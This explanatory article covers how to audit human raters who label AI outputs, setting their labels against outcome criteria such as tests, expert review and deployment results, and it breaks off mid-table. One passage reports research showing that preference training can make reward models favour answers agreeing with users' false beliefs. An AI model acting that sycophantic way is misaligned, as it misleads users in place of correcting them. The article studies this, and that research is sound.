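# Detecting unreliable human raters by how well their labels predict outcomes

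## How a human label can predict an outcome

Companies that develop AI models pay people, called raters, to judge the models' outputs. Each judgement a rater records is a label, which may be a preference between two answers, a score on a scale, or a verdict that an output is safe or unsafe. Developers use labels both to train models and to check whether the training worked, so an unreliable rater can harm both the training and the check. One way to find such raters is to see how well their labels predicted the truth about the rated outputs, once that truth has emerged or been established independently. Psychologists have long checked tests this way. An employer, for example, may compare scores on a hiring test with how well the people hired go on to do the job.

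### Where the labels go

Developers use human labels to fine-tune models, provide preference data for reinforcement learning, train AI systems that judge other AI systems, and measure quality directly (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2025, *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*).

To collect preference labels for NVIDIA's public dataset *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had two different models answer the same prompt and asked three to five raters to compare the answers independently. Each rater either placed the pair on a six-step scale, from the first answer being much better to the second being much better, or declared neither valid, and wrote a sentence or two of justification. More than 6,400 people took part, and those who rated code needed work experience in software engineering. Wang and colleagues then kept the three labels on each item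 that agreed most, dropped the item if those three lay more than two points apart, and averaged the labels that remained. This filtering relies on agreement between raters and doesn't compare labels with outcomes, such as whether the preferred code ran.

Comparisons like these usually train a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a single number for quality. The standard recipe, known as the Bradley–Terry model, turns the gap between two such numbers into the probability that a rater prefers answer y to answer y′:

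P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead gives 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded preferences as closely as possible. The developer then trains the main language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Some methods skip the reward model and train on the comparisons directly; *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) names Direct Preference Optimization as the most notable. Either way, the model is trained to match the raters' labels, so if raters prefer confident wrong answers, training will favour such answers too. An unreliable rater has many chances to do harm, because in production the cycle repeats with new preference data and updated reward models (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

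A safety label is simpler. It records whether a rater judged that an output breaks a written policy. A safety classifier is a model that learns to predict this label for new text, so that a developer can block or flag outputs that no person has read.

Labels can be used to compare models without training them. Raters score outputs from competing models, and the model with the higher average score is considered better. In the OpenAI data that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish re-analysed, 15 trained raters scored news summaries from 19 sources on seven-point scales for accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality.

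### Consistent and wrong

Raters can label an item consistently and still be wrong. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) argue that the field too often treats reliability as proof of validity. Reliability is how far repeated or parallel labels of the same item agree. Predictive validity is how strongly the labels are related to a criterion, which is a later or independent fact that the label is meant to predict and that serves as a working substitute for the truth. For code, a natural criterion is whether the answer passes tests run afterwards, but for much other content the criterion is harder to choose. Some of the practitioners whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed consider labels valid if a model built on them predicts accurately. That check is useful only if the model has to predict something other than more labels from the same raters.

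Suppose a rater approves a coding answer whenever the code has tidy comments and rejects it otherwise. The rater sees 20 answers, ten with tidy comments and ten without, and five in each group work. A month later the rater gives the same 20 answers the same verdicts, so reliability is perfect. But the approved answers work no more often than the rejected ones, so the verdicts predict whether the code works no better than a coin toss would. This case is plausible, since Wang and colleagues asked their code raters to consider, among other things, whether snippets had enough comments and followed established style. Both criteria are reasonable, but a program can meet them and still fail.

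This also happens with prose. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, imagine one rater who takes "helpful" to mean informative and another who takes it to mean emotionally supportive. The first may give the same answers on every repeat, and so appear very consistent, while measuring something other than what the developer intended.

Consistency misleads in these cases because some errors repeat. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) write a label as the item's true value plus an error with three parts: the difficulty of the item, which can mislead every rater in the same way; the rater's own stable tendencies; and situational noise, such as a lapse of attention. The noise is random error, which has no steady direction and changes from one occasion to the next. The other two parts are systematic error, which tends to recur when the same rater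 labels the same item again. In one of their illustrations, a rater twice marks as false the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of bone fractures.

Reliability is defined as the share of the variance in labels that is not random error, so stable mistakes count towards it. Suppose a rater's scores have a variance of 10, of which 4 comes from real quality, 4 from a consistent preference for comments that is unrelated to quality, and 2 from noise. Two rounds of scoring by this rater would correlate at (4 + 4)/10 = 0.80, which looks respectable, but the scores would correlate with real quality at √(4/10), or 0.63.

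All three kinds of error occur in real labels. Chew and colleagues analysed 500 pairs of sentences, for which four raters had judged whether the second followed from the first. The odds of an error varied most from item to item, less from rater to rater, and least from round to round (standard deviations of 0.74, 0.30 and 0.22 on the log-odds scale). But they counted a label as an error only if it differed from the inferred consensus, so a mistake the raters shared would have counted as correct.

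### Rater A

Rater A judges 200 coding answers. Later tests, whose results A never sees, show that 100 are correct and 100 are incorrect. A had approved 80 of the correct answers and 10 of the incorrect ones.

| | Correct by later tests | Incorrect by later tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved by A | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Rejected by A | 20 | 90 | 110 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The columns show how A rates correct and incorrect answers. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that A approves, which is 80 out of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of incorrect answers that A rejects, which is 90 out of 100, or 90%. A approves little bad code but rejects a fair amount of good code.

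A developer who uses the labels needs the rows instead, because the developer sees the label first and wants to know how likely the answer is to be correct. Of the 90 approved answers, 80 (89%) are correct, compared with 20 (18%) of the 110 rejected answers. Without A's labels, the best estimate for any answer in this batch would be 50%.

Those two row figures also fix the regression line, the straight line that turns a label into an expected value of the criterion. Write 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection, and likewise 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Then:

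expected share correct = 0.18 + 0.71 × label

The intercept, 0.18, is the share correct among answers with a label of 0. The slope, 0.71, is how much higher that share is among answers A approved, where it is 0.89. If A gave scores from one to seven instead of verdicts, the slope would be the expected increase in the share correct for each additional point.

The correlation expresses the strength of the relation on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means that approved and rejected answers are equally often correct. For a table with two rows and two columns it is:

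(80 × 90 − 20 × 10) / √(90 × 110 × 100 × 100) = 7,000 / 9,950 ≈ 0.70

The numerator is the product of the two cells in which A was right minus the product of the two in which A was wrong; the denominator adjusts for the row and column totals. The correlation equals the slope times the standard deviation of the labels, divided by the standard deviation of the outcomes. Since A approves 45% of the answers and 50% are correct, the two standard deviations are almost equal here, and so are the slope and correlation. On other material they may differ more. The rater who looked only at comments has an intercept of 0.50, a slope of 0 and a correlation of 0.

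A's figures may not hold for other raters or for other content types, meaning classes of rated items such as code, medical advice or political speech. A second rater's labels may track the tests less closely because that rater is stricter or less skilled. A may also be good at rating code but poor at rating medical advice, where fluent writing can hide a dangerous dose. Psychometricians, who study measurement by tests and ratings, use "differential validity" for a difference between such groups in the correlation of label with outcome, and "differential prediction" for a difference in the slope or intercept. A developer who pools all labels without checking for either assumes that an approval is equally strong evidence of a good outcome regardless of who gave it or what it was about.

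### Noise and shared error

Collecting more labels partly makes up for random error. If three raters each approve a correct answer with probability 0.8 and their errors are independent, the majority approves it with probability 0.90. With five raters, the probability is 0.94. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so halving it takes four times as many labels.

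Reward models tolerate considerable random error too. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replaced a share of the graded preference labels in a training set with random ones. They tested the resulting models on RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score. Average accuracy was 84.3% with the original labels, 80.4% with a quarter of them random, 75.7% with half random, and 53.2%, close to guessing, with all of them random. Randomizing half the labels lowered accuracy by almost nine points, but the model kept most of its advantage over guessing.

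Suppose three raters all skip the same check and so reject the same 20 correct answers. Their majority vote also rejects those 20, and so would the majority vote of thirty raters who skipped that check. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) calculate how this kind of shared error affects pooled preferences when stressful working conditions shift raters' judgement. If a fifth of the labels come from such conditions, and each of these is 15 percentage points more likely to favour a certain kind of answer, an even split becomes 53 to 47 (0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03), however many labels there are.

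Correlation between raters also makes a dataset less informative than the same number of independent labels. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200, one label each and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the effective number of independent labels is 1,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.1), or about 48. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these numbers for illustration. They know of no direct measurement of this correlation among raters of AI output, and the stress effect is still a hypothesis.

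There is better evidence that raters share a preference for agreeable answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) cites a finding by Sharma and colleagues that people tend to prefer answers that match a user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness. The paper proves that if raters' choices lean that way on average, measured in log-odds, a reward model that fits those choices perfectly will on average score agreeing with the user's false belief above correcting it. The proof assumes unlimited data, so collecting more labels would only make the model reproduce the raters' preference more exactly.

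They then took a set of questions in which the user states a mistaken belief, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored the answers with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. The experiment measured reward models rather than raters, so the result is consistent with the account but doesn't show where the bias toward agreement came from.

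A systematic error peculiar to one rater is an intermediate case. It may average out among hundreds of raters with different leanings, if each labels only a small share of the items. On specialised content, where few raters qualify, one rater's error can affect a large part of the data. Filtering by agreement does not reliably help. A rule like the one Wang and colleagues used, which keeps the three labels closest to one another, is good at removing stray errors. But when three raters share a mistake and a fourth does not, it discards the correct label.

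## What counts as ground truth for a label

Raters can share mistakes, so a developer needs a criterion that doesn't come from their labels. Most content types have several possible criteria, though none is perfect.

| Criterion | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests, which run code and compare the results with expected ones | Little to run, but someone has to write them | Inputs and properties that no test covers |
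| Computer-checked proofs | A precise specification and a proof | Whatever the specification leaves out; most prose has no specification |
| Resolved forecasts | A wait until the event happens or doesn't | The difference between good reasoning and good luck |
| Expert review | Hours of scarce, well-paid people | Errors the experts share |
| Planted items with known answers | Writing items, and replacing them once raters recognise them | Hard cases that nobody could have answered in advance |
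| Real-world outcomes and incidents | Months or years | Harm that nobody reports or traces back to the answer; anything never deployed |

### What the candidates can settle

A developer could compare a rater's verdict on a mathematical argument with a result checked in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. The comparison needs care, because whoever writes the formal version may repair a gap that the rater was right to object to. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean reduces the need for people to check the same mathematical work repeatedly. Lean can also be used to prove code correct for every possible input, whereas tests cover only chosen inputs. Proofs used to be too laborious for most purposes, but AI has made them easier. In *Lean* (2026), de Moura, the language's creator, describes how a general-purpose AI translated the compression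 library zlib into Lean in early 2026 and then proved the translated code correct.

A forecast can be checked once the outcome is known, but a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a rater's label was right. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) makes the general point that a good outcome is not the same as a good decision, because the outcome also depends on chance. Suppose a rater approves an answer that gives a bill an 80% chance of passing, and 80% is the best estimate anyone could have made. There is still a 20% chance that the bill fails and the rater looks wrong. This kind of luck mostly evens out over hundreds of forecasts, but not over ten. It also affects medical outcomes, since some patients recover after bad advice.

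Planted items give quick results, and a developer can mix them into ordinary work, but they may not resemble that work. One way to make them is to introduce an error into a correct answer. *Preference Proxy Evaluations* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for reward models and AI judges, avoided this method because the resulting pairs of correct and altered answers are unlike the answers a reward model is given in training. A rater who spots every planted error may still miss the errors that models make.

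A developer doesn't need an expensive criterion for every label. In *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) point out that the truth can often be obtained for at least some items, as when a biopsy confirms a tumour or an investigation confirms a fraud. They recommend using the truth instead of human labels for those items.

How raters rank can depend on the criterion used to judge them. Frick and colleagues measured how often AI judges and reward models picked the answer people preferred and how often they picked the correct one. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the preferred answer 67% of the time and a small reward model, Llama-3-OffsetBias, 59%. On programming problems with tests, Claude picked the correct answer 54% of the time and the small model 74%. These raters were machines, and the prompts differed between the two comparisons, but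 the same reversal can happen with human raters, since someone who is good at anticipating what users like may be poor at telling whether code works.

### Deficient and contaminated criteria

Industrial psychologists faced these problems long ago when choosing a criterion, the outcome that a hiring test should predict. SIOP's *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a teaching note from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, lists four ways a criterion can mislead, adapted from a 1950 paper by Brogden and Taylor. The two that matter most here are criterion deficiency and criterion contamination. A deficient criterion leaves out part of what matters. A contaminated one is affected by something extraneous, and in an audit of raters the most troublesome contaminant is the label itself.

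Tests that ignore security are a deficient criterion for code. Popular coding benchmarks check whether a program works and not whether it is secure, as *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) notes, citing early research that found about 40% of security-relevant completions vulnerable. Suppose 100 of 200 coding answers pass the functional tests, and 40 of those 100 have a security flaw. Raters B and C both reject all the answers that fail. B also rejects the 40 insecure ones, while C approves everything that works. Their labels correlate with the two possible criteria as follows:

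| | Passes functional tests | Passes functional tests and is secure |
|---|---|---|
| Rater B, who checks security | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Rater C, who doesn't | 1.00 | 0.65 |

A developer who relied on the functional tests would retrain or dismiss the more careful rater.

Security tests alone can pass a program that doesn't work, because a program that removes the operation the user asked for may have no vulnerability left to find. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) therefore counts an answer as good only if it passes both functional and security tests. Using both can still mislabel programs. In BaxBench, a benchmark of server programs, each task has only one to four security tests, according to *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026). The same paper found functional tests that used values the task never mentioned, some of which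 broke security requirements, so correct programs failed. A rater who correctly approved one of these programs would appear to be wrong.

The standard example of contamination in personnel psychology is a supervisor who rates an employee's decisions after learning that the employee did very well on the hiring test. SIOP warns in its note that knowing the score may influence the rating as much as the employee's ability does. The equivalent in AI is an expert who reviews an answer while seeing the first rater's label.

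Suppose half of a set of answers are good, and a rater labels them by tossing a coin. An expert who judged independently would agree with the rater half the time, and the correlation would be 0. Now suppose the expert sees the labels, copies them on 30% of the items and judges the other 70% perfectly. They then agree on 65% of items (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.50), and the correlation is 0.30, so the rater appears to have some skill only because the expert copied some of the labels.

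*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* provides experimental evidence that people defer in this way. Participants judged legal cases from testimony and saw an AI system's verdict either before or after giving their own. In both experiments, when the AI was wrong, those who judged first stayed closer to what the testimony indicated. A colleague's label may have a larger or smaller effect than an AI verdict, but hiding the first label from the expert takes almost no effort.

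### A noisy criterion creates a false difference

Random error in the criterion also distorts the comparison, even when the criterion covers everything that matters and nobody has seen the labels. Suppose experts score each answer, and each score is the answer's true quality plus random error. The error spreads the scores out more widely but has no connection with the rater's labels, so it weakens the correlation between the two:

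observed correlation = true correlation × √(criterion reliability)

The true correlation is the one a developer would find with a criterion free of random error. Take raters whose labels have a true correlation of 0.6 with quality on both code and medical advice. Automatic tests of code give nearly the same result on every run, so their reliability might be 0.9. Doctors who review medical advice agree less, so the reliability of one doctor's score might be 0.5. Then:

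- on code, the observed correlation is 0.6 × √0.9 = 0.57;
- on medical advice, it is 0.6 × √0.5 = 0.42.

The raters are as good at judging medical advice as they are at the other task, and the whole gap of 0.15 comes from the criterion. A developer who saw only these results might wrongly conclude that raters struggle with medical advice.

Using more doctors per answer would raise reliability but cost more. If their errors are independent, the average of k doctors' judgments has a reliability of 0.5k / (1 + 0.5(k − 1)). Two doctors per answer would raise the reliability to 0.67 and the observed correlation to 0.49. Nine would match the tests' reliability of 0.9.

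The formula depends on the criterion's errors being unrelated to the rater's. If fluent writing misleads both doctors and raters, their shared mistakes count as agreement and push the correlation up. Resnick and colleagues give an example in which the criterion is right on 90% of items. A rater who labelled every item correctly would match it 90% of the time, but so would a rater who was right on only 80% of items, if they shared all of the criterion's mistakes and made an equal number elsewhere. The match rate can't distinguish the two. The example concerns software classifiers, but the arithmetic is the same for a human rater. Resnick and colleagues also show that a larger panel doesn't always help, because one person's labels can rank two classifiers correctly when the majority vote of three ranks them in the wrong order.

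### Harm that nobody sees

Real-world outcomes avoid many of these problems, but a rater's label can determine whether the outcome is observed at all. If a rater rejects an answer as unsafe and the developer blocks it, no user reads it and nobody learns whether it would have done harm. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), where "labels" means recorded outcomes, not raters' judgements. In their example, a court learns whether a defendant would fail to return only if the judge releases the defendant on bail.

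Suppose rater D reviews 1,000 outputs and rejects 300. The developer deploys the other 700, and 35 of them cause harm, so 95% of D's approvals were sound. These outcomes don't show how much harm D prevented, because the rejected outputs were never deployed. If none of the 300 would have caused harm, D prevented no harm and blocked 300 good answers. If all of them would have, D caught 300 of 335 harmful outputs, or about 90%. The correlation from the first section can't be computed here, because every deployed output has the same label.

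Lenders also see repayment outcomes only for the loans they grant. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which testing credit algorithms on approved applicants misrepresented the algorithms' accuracy for applicants in general. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls trying to evaluate an AI system with a small-loans company's records. If the AI would have refused a loan that an officer had granted, the repayment record showed who was right, but there was no such record when the AI would have granted a loan that an officer had refused. Similarly, a developer who asks a second rater to review old safety decisions can use outcomes to check the cases that only the second rater rejected, but not those that only the second rater approved.

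Randomization recovers part of what is missing. D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues about comparing two decision processes that each handle a random share of cases. Suppose the developer sends 1,000 random outputs to D and another 1,000 to rater E, and follows each rater's verdicts:

| | Rejected | Deployed | Deployed and harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater D | 300 | 700 | 35 |
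| Rater E | 200 | 800 | 50 |

Outputs were assigned to D and E at random, so both batches should contain about the same number of harmful ones, although that number is unknown. E let through 15 more harmful outputs than D, so D must have caught about 15 more. D also rejected 100 more outputs overall, so about 85 of those extra rejections were harmless. The developer can therefore weigh stopping about 15 harmful outputs against losing about 85 harmless ones, without having seen the outcome of any rejected output.

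The method gives the difference between what the two raters caught, but not the total for either. It also assumes that an output does the same harm whoever approved it, and that one decision doesn't affect the outcome of another. Without random assignment, the developer can try to use the differences in the rules raters apply. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) works out when these differences are enough to determine error rates exactly, and calls the required assumptions overly strong.

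A label can also change an outcome without blocking it. If a rater flags a medical answer as risky and the developer adds a warning, users may be more careful and avoid harm. The flag then looks like a false alarm because the warning prevented the harm. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) treats such intervention effects and selective labels as separate problems that both arise because decisions affect outcomes.

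Neither problem arises when the criterion doesn't depend on what the developer did with the label. Developers can still run rejected code in an isolated test environment, and experts can review a random sample of rejected answers that users will never see. Expert review reintroduces noise, but a noisy criterion that covers all items is often more useful than a better one limited to approved items.

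### Error and legitimate disagreement

All of this assumes that each item has a correct label. Some items may not have one, and a rater who disagrees with the others on those items may be neither careless nor mistaken.

Resnick and colleagues contrast a tumour, which is either present or not, with a joke, which can be funny to one person and not to another. Much of what raters judge lies in between, such as whether a post is "dehumanizing". Many platforms hold that their detailed rules determine the answer, so disagreement only means the post is hard to judge. On another view, the rules give general guidance, and a post that 60% of raters find dehumanizing is somewhat dehumanizing, while one that 90% find dehumanizing is very much so. The 40% who disagree about the first post are then not making an error, as they would be if the rules determined the answer.

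A single item can involve both facts and matters of opinion. An answer about assisted dying may misstate which countries allow it, which anyone can check. It may also lean towards one side, but whether it does depends on where the reader thinks the middle is. A rater who gives the answer a single score combines a judgement that could be wrong with one that perhaps could not. Judgements about length are a common example of the second kind. One rater may find a long answer thorough while another finds it tiresome, and no later event will show which of them was right.

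One can argue from cases like these that predictive validity is sometimes undefined. It is a correlation, so every item must have a criterion value. When two labels are equally reasonable, or the answer depends on people's values, no fact determines what that criterion value should be. A developer can always use the majority's label instead, but the correlation then measures how closely a rater agrees with the majority.

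The usual reply is to choose a narrower criterion. One option is a written policy, which can replace a question that may have no right answer, such as "Is this answer irresponsible?", with one that nearly always has one, such as "Does it state a dose of a prescription drug without advising the reader to consult a doctor?" The other is the view of a stated population. Whether a joke is offensive may be a matter of values, but the share of Kenyan adults who find it offensive is a fact that a survey can estimate, although some people's opinions will change between surveys.

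This reply works only for the narrower question. A rater who misapplies the rule about doses may still be a good judge of irresponsible answers, because the rule may leave out much of what makes an answer irresponsible, which is criterion deficiency again. The reply also requires that the developer asked the rater the narrower question. Someone who was asked for a personal opinion and gave it honestly wasn't asked to predict what Kenyan adults think, and removing such people for a low correlation risks removing minority views.

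When the criterion is a population's view, Resnick and colleagues advise against reducing it to a majority vote. They would compare each label with one person's judgement at a time and average the results. Suppose a rater calls a post acceptable when 60% of the population finds it dehumanizing. The rater scores 0 against the majority vote, and would also score 0 if 90% found it dehumanizing. The rater scores 0.4 against individuals in the first case and 0.1 in the second, so disagreeing with nearly everyone lowers the score more than taking the less popular side when opinion is divided.

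### When more than one label is reasonable

A single rater may also find more than one label reasonable for the same item. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied this condition, which they call rating indeterminacy, in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. It arises when the instructions allow several valid readings. Most rating tasks hide it by forcing raters to pick one label.

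The paper's first version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), separates three sources of variation in human labels: real differences in how people interpret the task, errors such as lapses of attention, and the effect of being forced to choose. Forced choice alone can reverse a majority. Suppose 30% of raters think only "toxic" is a reasonable label for a comment, 30% think only "not toxic" is, and 40% think either is reasonable. If nine in ten of that last group pick "not toxic", 34% of all raters choose "toxic" (0.30 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.34) and 66% choose "not toxic". If nine in ten pick "toxic" instead, perhaps because the instructions stress caution, the percentages swap, even though no rater's view of the comment has changed.

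Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters to mark every label they consider reasonable. In the example, 70% would mark "toxic" and 70% "not toxic", regardless of which label the undecided raters would pick if forced to choose one. They compared this method with forced choice for selecting an AI judge, on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial language models. The judge that scored best against forced choices performed up to 31% worse than the one their method selected. This happens because people and models choose differently when both labels seem reasonable, so a model can appear to disagree with people even when it considers the same labels reasonable.

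They tested AI judges, and the 31% is the largest gap they report, not a typical one. Still, the same effect can occur when a human rater's labels are checked against a forced-choice majority. In the example, a rater who usually chooses "toxic" when unsure would be marked wrong under the first set of instructions and right under the second. With the fuller responses, a developer could count a label as an error only when few qualified people consider it reasonable, and could leave the example comment out of the audit.

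## What agreement and consistency reveal without ground truth

Many developers have no criterion for the items they most want to check, such as open-ended advice or borderline safety cases. They can still compare a rater's labels with other raters' labels, or with the same rater's labels on another occasion. If an item has one correct answer, two raters who give it opposite verdicts can't both be right. So if two raters disagree on 30% of such items, their error rates add up to at least 30%, and at least one of them is wrong on 15% of the items or more. Likewise, if a single rater changes the verdict on 20% of repeated items, at least 10% of that rater's verdicts on the repeated items, counting both rounds, are wrong. Agreement doesn't set a similar upper limit on error rates, because raters can make the same mistakes.

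### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters who approve nearly everything will agree most of the time even if neither reads the outputs. Cohen's kappa, the best-known chance-corrected measure of agreement, allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each kept their own approval rate but approved items at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

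Suppose two raters each judge 90% of good outputs and 90% of bad outputs correctly, and their errors are independent. They will agree on 82% of outputs (0.9² + 0.1²), whatever the mix of good and bad. If half the outputs are good, each rater approves half of them, chance agreement is 50%, and kappa is 0.64. If 95% are good, each rater approves 86%, chance agreement is 76%, and kappa drops to 0.25, although the raters are as accurate as before. A developer who compares kappa between content types may therefore mistake a difference in the base rate (the share of outputs that are good) for a difference in the raters.

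Agreement is also harder to measure when raters give scores on a scale. *An Overview of Interrater Agreement on Likert Scales for Researchers and Practitioners* notes that most agreement measures depend on the number of response options, because scores on a longer scale have more room to vary. One remedy it describes is to divide the standard deviation by the mean score. For harm ratings with a standard deviation of 10 points, this gives 0.5 if the mean is 20 but 0.125 if the mean is 80. If the developer reversed the scale to measure safety instead of harm, the two figures would swap.

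### Asking the same rater again

Repeat-rating consistency is how often a rater who sees an item again gives it the same label, or nearly the same score. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. They suggest placing repeats at least 20 items apart so that the rater doesn't just remember the first answer. For 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, repeating 5% would add $250 to the original $5,000. With only 15 to 20 repeats per rater, this check can identify only the least consistent raters, because a rater whose true consistency is 80% will often score between 70% and 90% on 20 repeats.

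Few public datasets include deliberate repeats, so in the same paper (ICML 2026), Ghafouri's team searched two existing datasets for near-repeats. One was PRISM, which records people's scores for chatbot answers. The other was *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated the same 150 prompts for harm, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri's team used software that measures similarity of meaning to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by 15 points or more.

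| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 of 683 (20%) | 240 of 673 (36%) |
| Inconsistent share for the median rater | 56% | 37% |

The PRISM rate depends heavily on which pairs are counted. It was 55% in a robustness check that used 43,933 pairs instead of 683. Both datasets' rates probably also overstate how often raters contradicted themselves. Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, 135 had the same prompt but only 65 also had the same answer, and a person may reasonably score different answers differently. In 392 of the 673 PluriHarms comparisons, the researchers themselves judged one prompt in the pair more harmful than the other.

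Clear contradictions remain even under stricter counts. In 44 PRISM cases the prompt, answer and model were identical, yet the scores differed by 35 points on average. One person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 as "non-attitudes", meaning scores from someone with no real preference to report, and 14 as preferences made up on the spot. That classification is partly circular, because one of its tests was whether the content gave any plausible basis for a preference, which greetings by their nature do not.

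The clearest evidence in PluriHarms comes from three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. In 17% of comparisons, a rater's scores for the two prompts in a pair were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

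Ghafouri's team measured each rater's inconsistency in PluriHarms and found that it varied smoothly, with no separate cluster of careless people, so nothing suggests that a few bad raters caused most of the inconsistency. Age, politics, education and personality measures predicted almost none of the variation. In the team's statistical model, inconsistency varied more between the prompts' harm themes, such as privacy or self-harm, than between raters (a variance of 0.036 against 0.008). A ranking of raters by consistency may therefore mostly reflect which prompts each rater was given, unless the developer adjusts for that.

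### Inconsistency and harm ratings

That rater-level measure compares a rater's scores on prompts that share a theme, not on repeated prompts. Three language models sorted the PluriHarms prompts into 36 themes, and the researchers kept only the assignments on which all three agreed. For each rater and theme with at least five prompts, they divided the variance of the rater's scores within the theme by the variance expected in a random set of the same size drawn from that rater's own scores. A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary about as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts, which the researchers take as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

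Raters with higher ratios gave lower harm ratings, with a correlation of −0.65. The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13 points higher on average than the other half. Ghafouri's team conclude that inconsistency involves a bias towards permissive judgements as well as noise.

They then simulated a small labelling project. For each prompt they repeatedly drew five raters and took the majority verdict, counting a score above 50 as harmful. According to the abstract, filtering out the most inconsistent raters changed the verdict for 18.6% of prompts, but the appendix gives a lower figure. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict for 17 of the 150 prompts (11%). Drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for another 11. The 18.6% appears to combine the two, since together they make 28 prompts, or 18.7%. The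 changed verdicts can't be checked for accuracy because the dataset has no criterion for harm. The filter also kept raters who give higher scores in general, so some verdicts would have changed even if those raters were no better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

The ratio may not measure carelessness. Li and colleagues deliberately varied how harmful the prompts were. A language model wrote 11 versions of each starting prompt, from benign to clearly harmful, and the final set included prompts from all 11 levels. A rater who notices these differences will give a wide range of scores within a theme and so may look inconsistent. Random clicking could also produce a negative correlation. Someone who clicks at random across the scale averages about 50 and has a ratio near 1, so if attentive raters average well above 50, inattentive raters will look permissive even if they have no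 such tendency.

The scale may also contribute. On a scale from 0 to 100, scores with a mean of 50 can have a standard deviation of up to 50, but scores with a mean of 90 can have one of at most 30 (the square root of 90 × 10). In *Sidelining the Mean*, Mestdagh, Pe and colleagues call variability on bounded scales "severely confounded with the mean", and *Under my umbrella* also notes that scores clustered at either end of a scale have smaller standard deviations. PluriHarms shows the effect at the bottom of the scale. Two equivalent, harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs each averaged 6 points, and only 5% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart, compared with 22% and 24% for the other two pairs of equivalent prompts.

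Dividing by each rater's own variance removes some of this effect but not all of it. Suppose two raters rank ten prompts identically, but one of them adds 30 points to every score, up to the limit of 100:

| | Scores in a serious theme | Scores in a mild theme | Ratio, serious | Ratio, mild | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient rater | 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
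| Strict rater | 80, 90, 100, 100, 100 | 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.35 |

In the serious theme, the ceiling makes the strict rater look more than twice as consistent. The mild theme largely offsets this, so the averages are close. With two serious themes for every mild one, the averages would move further apart, to 0.35 and 0.42. The ceiling could therefore produce part of the −0.65 if many themes lie near the top of the scale, and probably little of it otherwise. A developer could check this by repeating the analysis with a measure of spread that corrects for the mean, such as the one Mestdagh and colleagues propose.

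### Whether consistent raters are more accurate

As Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge, having raters label the same items again can't reveal a rater who consistently interprets "helpful" in a way the developer didn't intend. Finding such a rater requires other methods, such as Rasch models, which test whether raters use a scale in the same way.

Testing whether consistency tracks validity requires raters whose labels can be compared with a criterion. Lin (2026), in *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, made this comparison for 880 language-model raters, created by combining 11 open models with different instructions, answer formats and scoring rules. Each rater assessed 189 interviews, and the criterion was the participant's own answers to a standard depression questionnaire. Lin measured validity as the chance that a rater gave a higher score to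 a participant above the questionnaire's screening threshold than to one below it. No clinicians rated the interviews, so the study can't show how human raters would compare.

Lin then calculated several checks that need no criterion and correlated each with validity across raters:

| Check | 189 original interviews | 86 new interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Internal consistency: do a rater's scores for the eight symptoms rise and fall together? | 0.02 | −0.06 |
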